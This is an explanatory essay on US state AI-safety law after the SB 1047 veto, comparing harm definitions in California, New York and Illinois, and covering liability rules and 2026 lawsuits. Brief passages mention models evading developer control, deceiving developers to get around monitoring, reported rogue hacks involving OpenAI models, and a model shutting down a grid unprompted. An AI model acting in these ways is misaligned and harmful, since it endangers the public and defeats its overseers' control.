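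Private lawsuits might have become easier too. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A family whose relative died in an attack could not have sued under SB 1047, but it could have sued for ordinary negligence and cited the developer's violation of the bill. This would have helped most if the developer had broken a specific rule, such as the duty to assess its model before release. If the family's only argument was that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, citing the bill would have added little, because the family already had to prove that to show negligence.

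## What happened to the wording after the veto?

The phrase "caused or materially enabled" reappeared in two later bills, but no state has kept it. New York put it into a law in December 2025 and repealed that law about three months later. An Illinois senator used it in a 2026 bill that would have protected AI companies from lawsuits. California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that refer instead to the risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe.

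### The veto message

None of the reasons in Newsom's (2024) *SB 1047 Veto Message* concerned the harm standard. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI was developing.

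Newsom never mentioned critical harm, enabling or developers' liability. His closest remark was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This resembles the critics' complaint about breadth, but he was objecting to which systems had to follow the rules, not which harms counted. A company with a covered model would have needed a protocol and an auditor even if its customers only used the model to book appointments. The harm standard partly addressed this objection, because most of the required precautions had to cover only critical harms.

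Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair description, but the two criticisms are compatible, since a bill can cover too much in some areas and too little in others. Newsom may also have had reasons he left out of the message, and he had heard many complaints about liability. Still, nothing in the message suggests that a narrower phrase than "materially enabled" would have saved the bill.

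### From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener also wrote. Like SB 1047, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. So Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was not absolute, and SB 53's much lighter duties more likely explain why he signed it.

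The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

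- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the large-scale harm and these three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. But the enacted text requires both the harm and one of the kinds of conduct, so a model that helps with a weapon creates a catastrophic risk only if the result could be harm on that scale.

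| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the harm | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Help with weapons | Any material help | "Expert-level assistance" |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, conducted by a model or with its "precise instructions" | On any target, with no meaningful human oversight |
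| Catch-all for other grave harms | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute, with damages available separately | $1 million |

Taken alone, "materially contribute" is probably broader than "materially enabled". A model that raises a skilled group's chance of success from 40% to 70% materially contributes to the group's attack, even if it is not a but-for cause.

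The rest of the definition is mostly narrower than SB 1047's. Requiring expert-level assistance addresses the worry that SB 1047 might cover a model that translated a terrorist's emails or repaired an inventory program. It is not clear whether teaching routine laboratory skills would meet this requirement. A model that teaches a novice to grow cells does what a good instructor would do, but a court might not call an undergraduate technique "expert-level".

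The change is greatest for cyberattacks. If a model wrote a working attack on a power grid and a criminal gang carried it out, the damage could have been a critical harm under SB 1047. Under SB 53, damage of any size would ordinarily fall outside the definition because humans conducted the attack. If the gang only named a target and an AI agent did everything else, someone could argue that there was no meaningful oversight, but the law does not define "meaningful."

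SB 53 is broader in some respects. If the property damage exceeded $1 billion, it would cover the risk of a radioactive device contaminating a port without hurting anyone, which SB 1047's weapons category left out. SB 53's third kind of conduct, in which a model evades control, has no equivalent in SB 1047's list and does not require a crime.

SB 53 also adopts two of Anthropic's 2024 requests. It has no catch-all category of harm, so help with a truck bomb would not count, and it excludes all "lawful activity of the federal government". Its single-incident requirement makes it harder to add up small losses from a campaign of automated extortion.

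### Information from other models

SB 53 replaces SB 1047's "ordinary person" test for public information. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model".

The words "substantially similar form" largely settle the argument over obscure virology papers. If a model combines the papers into a plan for a weapon, nothing substantially similar to the plan is public, even though the separate papers are. The new wording also doesn't depend on how much an ordinary person understands, so a detailed recipe in a specialist journal can now count as public even if most people could not follow it.

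A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The definition has no minimum size, so a cheap general-purpose model no longer counts as a public source, and neither does a small one trained on a larger model's answers.

A specialized model might still count as "a source other than a foundation model". For example, if a laboratory published a model trained only on protein sequences, its output could qualify as information from such a source. This is an awkward result, because Newsom's veto message had warned about small, specialized models. It is also unclear how the wording applies when a foundation model writes something dangerous and a person posts it on an ordinary website.

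The change simplifies the baseline for evaluators. A comparison group should have search engines and textbooks but no general-purpose AI, which is close to what Hong and colleagues gave theirs in a laboratory trial.

SB 53 also fixes two smaller problems in SB 1047. Its exclusion for models combined with other software depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm, rather than to the other software's abilities. For whistleblowers, the Legislature wrote a second definition of catastrophic risk that covers foundation models of any size, which avoids SB 1047's inconsistency about smaller models. However, the protection now extends only to employees responsible for managing the most serious risks at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

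### Why the phrase drew less opposition in SB 53

SB 53 uses its definition mainly to determine what developers must disclose. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

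SB 53 does not impose SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on risky releases, and it does not let the Attorney General recover damages for a disaster. Its penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If one of these developers promised to test whether its model could help with pathogens and skipped the test, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million without having to show that anyone was hurt. The developer would not violate SB 53 merely because a terrorist used the model in an attack, provided it had run every test it promised.

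Developers also choose their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A court would therefore rarely have to decide how much help is "material" and would more often compare what a company did with what it had promised. The weakness is that a company can lower its legal exposure by promising less, and SB 53 lacks SB 1047's check on the quality of the plan.

This probably explains most of the difference in opposition. A company can accept a vague definition if the worst consequence is a longer report, and SB 53 did not hold it responsible for what strangers did with its model. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) is more critical, describing SB 53 as a law that traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. For example, a version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy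 and Consumer Protection analyzed in the summer of 2025 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed TechNet, a technology trade group, among the groups that opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it, although some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Other things had changed since 2024. An expert group that Newsom convened had published recommendations, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered.

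New York's Legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that kept both SB 1047's phrase and a ban on risky releases. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) that developers would face "massive liability based on the actions of others". Critics had made the same complaint about SB 1047, but New York's bill went much further than California's to protect developers from such liability.

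### New York tries to define the standard

The bill was State Senator Andrew Gounardes's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's handling of a frontier model. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by a model acting largely on its own.

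Unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act included an explicit rule for harms that another person inflicted. The rule changed twice.

| Version | Link to the harm | When harm by another person counted |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced March 2025 | "Caused or materially enabled" | The developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" |
| Passed June 2025 | "Caused or materially enabled" | The activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated it |
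| 2026 replacement | "Materially contribute" | No special rule |

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is very close to the substantial-help reading of SB 1047. A model that raised a group's chance of success from 40% to 70% would clearly have met that standard, but one that raised a novice's chance from 2% to 3% would have remained a hard case. This suggests that California could have defined "materially enabled" in one sentence, though that sentence might not have settled every case.

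The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed defined critical harm much more strictly. Its third condition, that the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm, is the best answer in any of these bills to the comparison with electric motors. A motor maker has no reasonable way to stop a customer from building a guided bomb, so the resulting deaths would not have counted as a critical harm under New York's wording. SB 1047 would have left that problem to the standard of reasonable care.

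Under the same condition, an attack was not a critical harm if "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" could not have prevented it. The ban on risky releases therefore might not have covered the risk from publishing the weights of a model so dangerous that no safeguard would work once strangers had copies. The state could have replied that keeping the weights private is itself a security measure. That reply seems right, but the drafters could have made it unnecessary by adding the decision not to release a model to that list.

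The "probable consequence" condition was a bigger problem. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is not a probable consequence in the ordinary sense, even if it would kill 100,000 people. Read literally, the condition would have excluded most of the catastrophes the bill was about. Lawyers sometimes use the phrase for anything reasonably foreseeable, so a court would have had good reason to read it that way here.

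Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the entire article with a new one of the same name. The new definition of catastrophic risk copies SB 53's almost word for word. New York's legislators also copied California's finding that AI could help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

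Hochul had signed the replacement by March 27, 2026, when MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that it added reporting and registration requirements. The replacement also removed the phrase "caused or materially enabled", the three-part rule on other people's conduct, and the ban on risky releases. The new article of law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

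The replacement bill kept the substance of one sentence about other people's responsibility. The New York State Assembly's copy of that bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, but it does not specify when a court should accept that argument. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

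### Illinois uses the phrase to limit liability

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. The kinds of harm it listed were similar to New York's.

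This bill would have had the opposite effect from SB 1047. A developer would not have been liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol. It could also have qualified for this protection in other ways, such as by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. An injured person can ordinarily sue for carelessness, but the bill would have removed that option for the largest disasters.

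This would have reversed the usual positions in court. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have wanted a broad reading of "materially enabled" and the developer a narrow one. Under SB 3444, a developer might have argued that its model had materially enabled an attack in order to claim the protection. Such arguments would probably have been rare, because victims would struggle to win a negligence case over a model that had hardly helped the attacker.

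The size threshold would have mattered more. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that a terrorist needs to make a chemical weapon, and the attack kills 99 people and seriously injures nobody else. The families could sue for negligence. If the attack killed 100 people, a developer that met the bill's conditions would be protected. It is hard to see why a developer should be less liable for the same carelessness when it does more harm.

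Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic supported a rival bill with more extensive duties. Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. According to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, with no committee vote recorded.

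Illinois instead enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). SB 1047 would also have required such audits, but California's SB 53 does not. The Illinois act's engrossed text uses "materially contribute", as SB 53 does.

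### Causation when a model acts by itself

California also changed its general liability law in 2025. Assembly Bill 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so a developer can no longer avoid liability by claiming that its own model's action was an intervening act.

AB 316 does not make developers automatically liable. A plaintiff still has to prove causation, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore matters when a model shuts down a power grid unprompted, but changes little when a criminal uses a model to do so.

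### The first test of the new definitions

In 2026, OpenAI's models were involved in several cybersecurity incidents, including one at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener called this a mistake.

The law's definitions show how such a gap can arise. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if that risk has materialized, which suggests more than 50 serious casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can qualify without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater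 catastrophic risk. A hack that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars can easily fall outside all of these definitions.

SB 1047 would have been more likely to require a report, because an incident only had to increase the risk of a critical harm. The older bill's broader approach had a clear advantage here, because a near miss is often the best warning of a disaster and takes little effort to report.

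The Legislature could lower the reporting threshold without changing anything else. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had other laws to use. In late September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena connected to a continuing investigation, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

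California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The legal theory is much older than any AI law and does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The suit supports Wiener's 2024 argument that existing law already exposed developers to broad claims, though a court has yet to decide whether this one succeeds.

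LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a November suit in which private groups ask a court to halt further development at five leading AI companies. These groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, because only the Attorney General can seek them.

The federal government could still displace the state definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order in which President Donald Trump suggests several ways to challenge such laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the definitions stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

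All three states also let developers satisfy some requirements by following a federal standard that state officials have approved. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the California and New York provisions cover only incident reporting. In Illinois, the federal standard must also match the state's requirements for audits and for assessing catastrophic risk.
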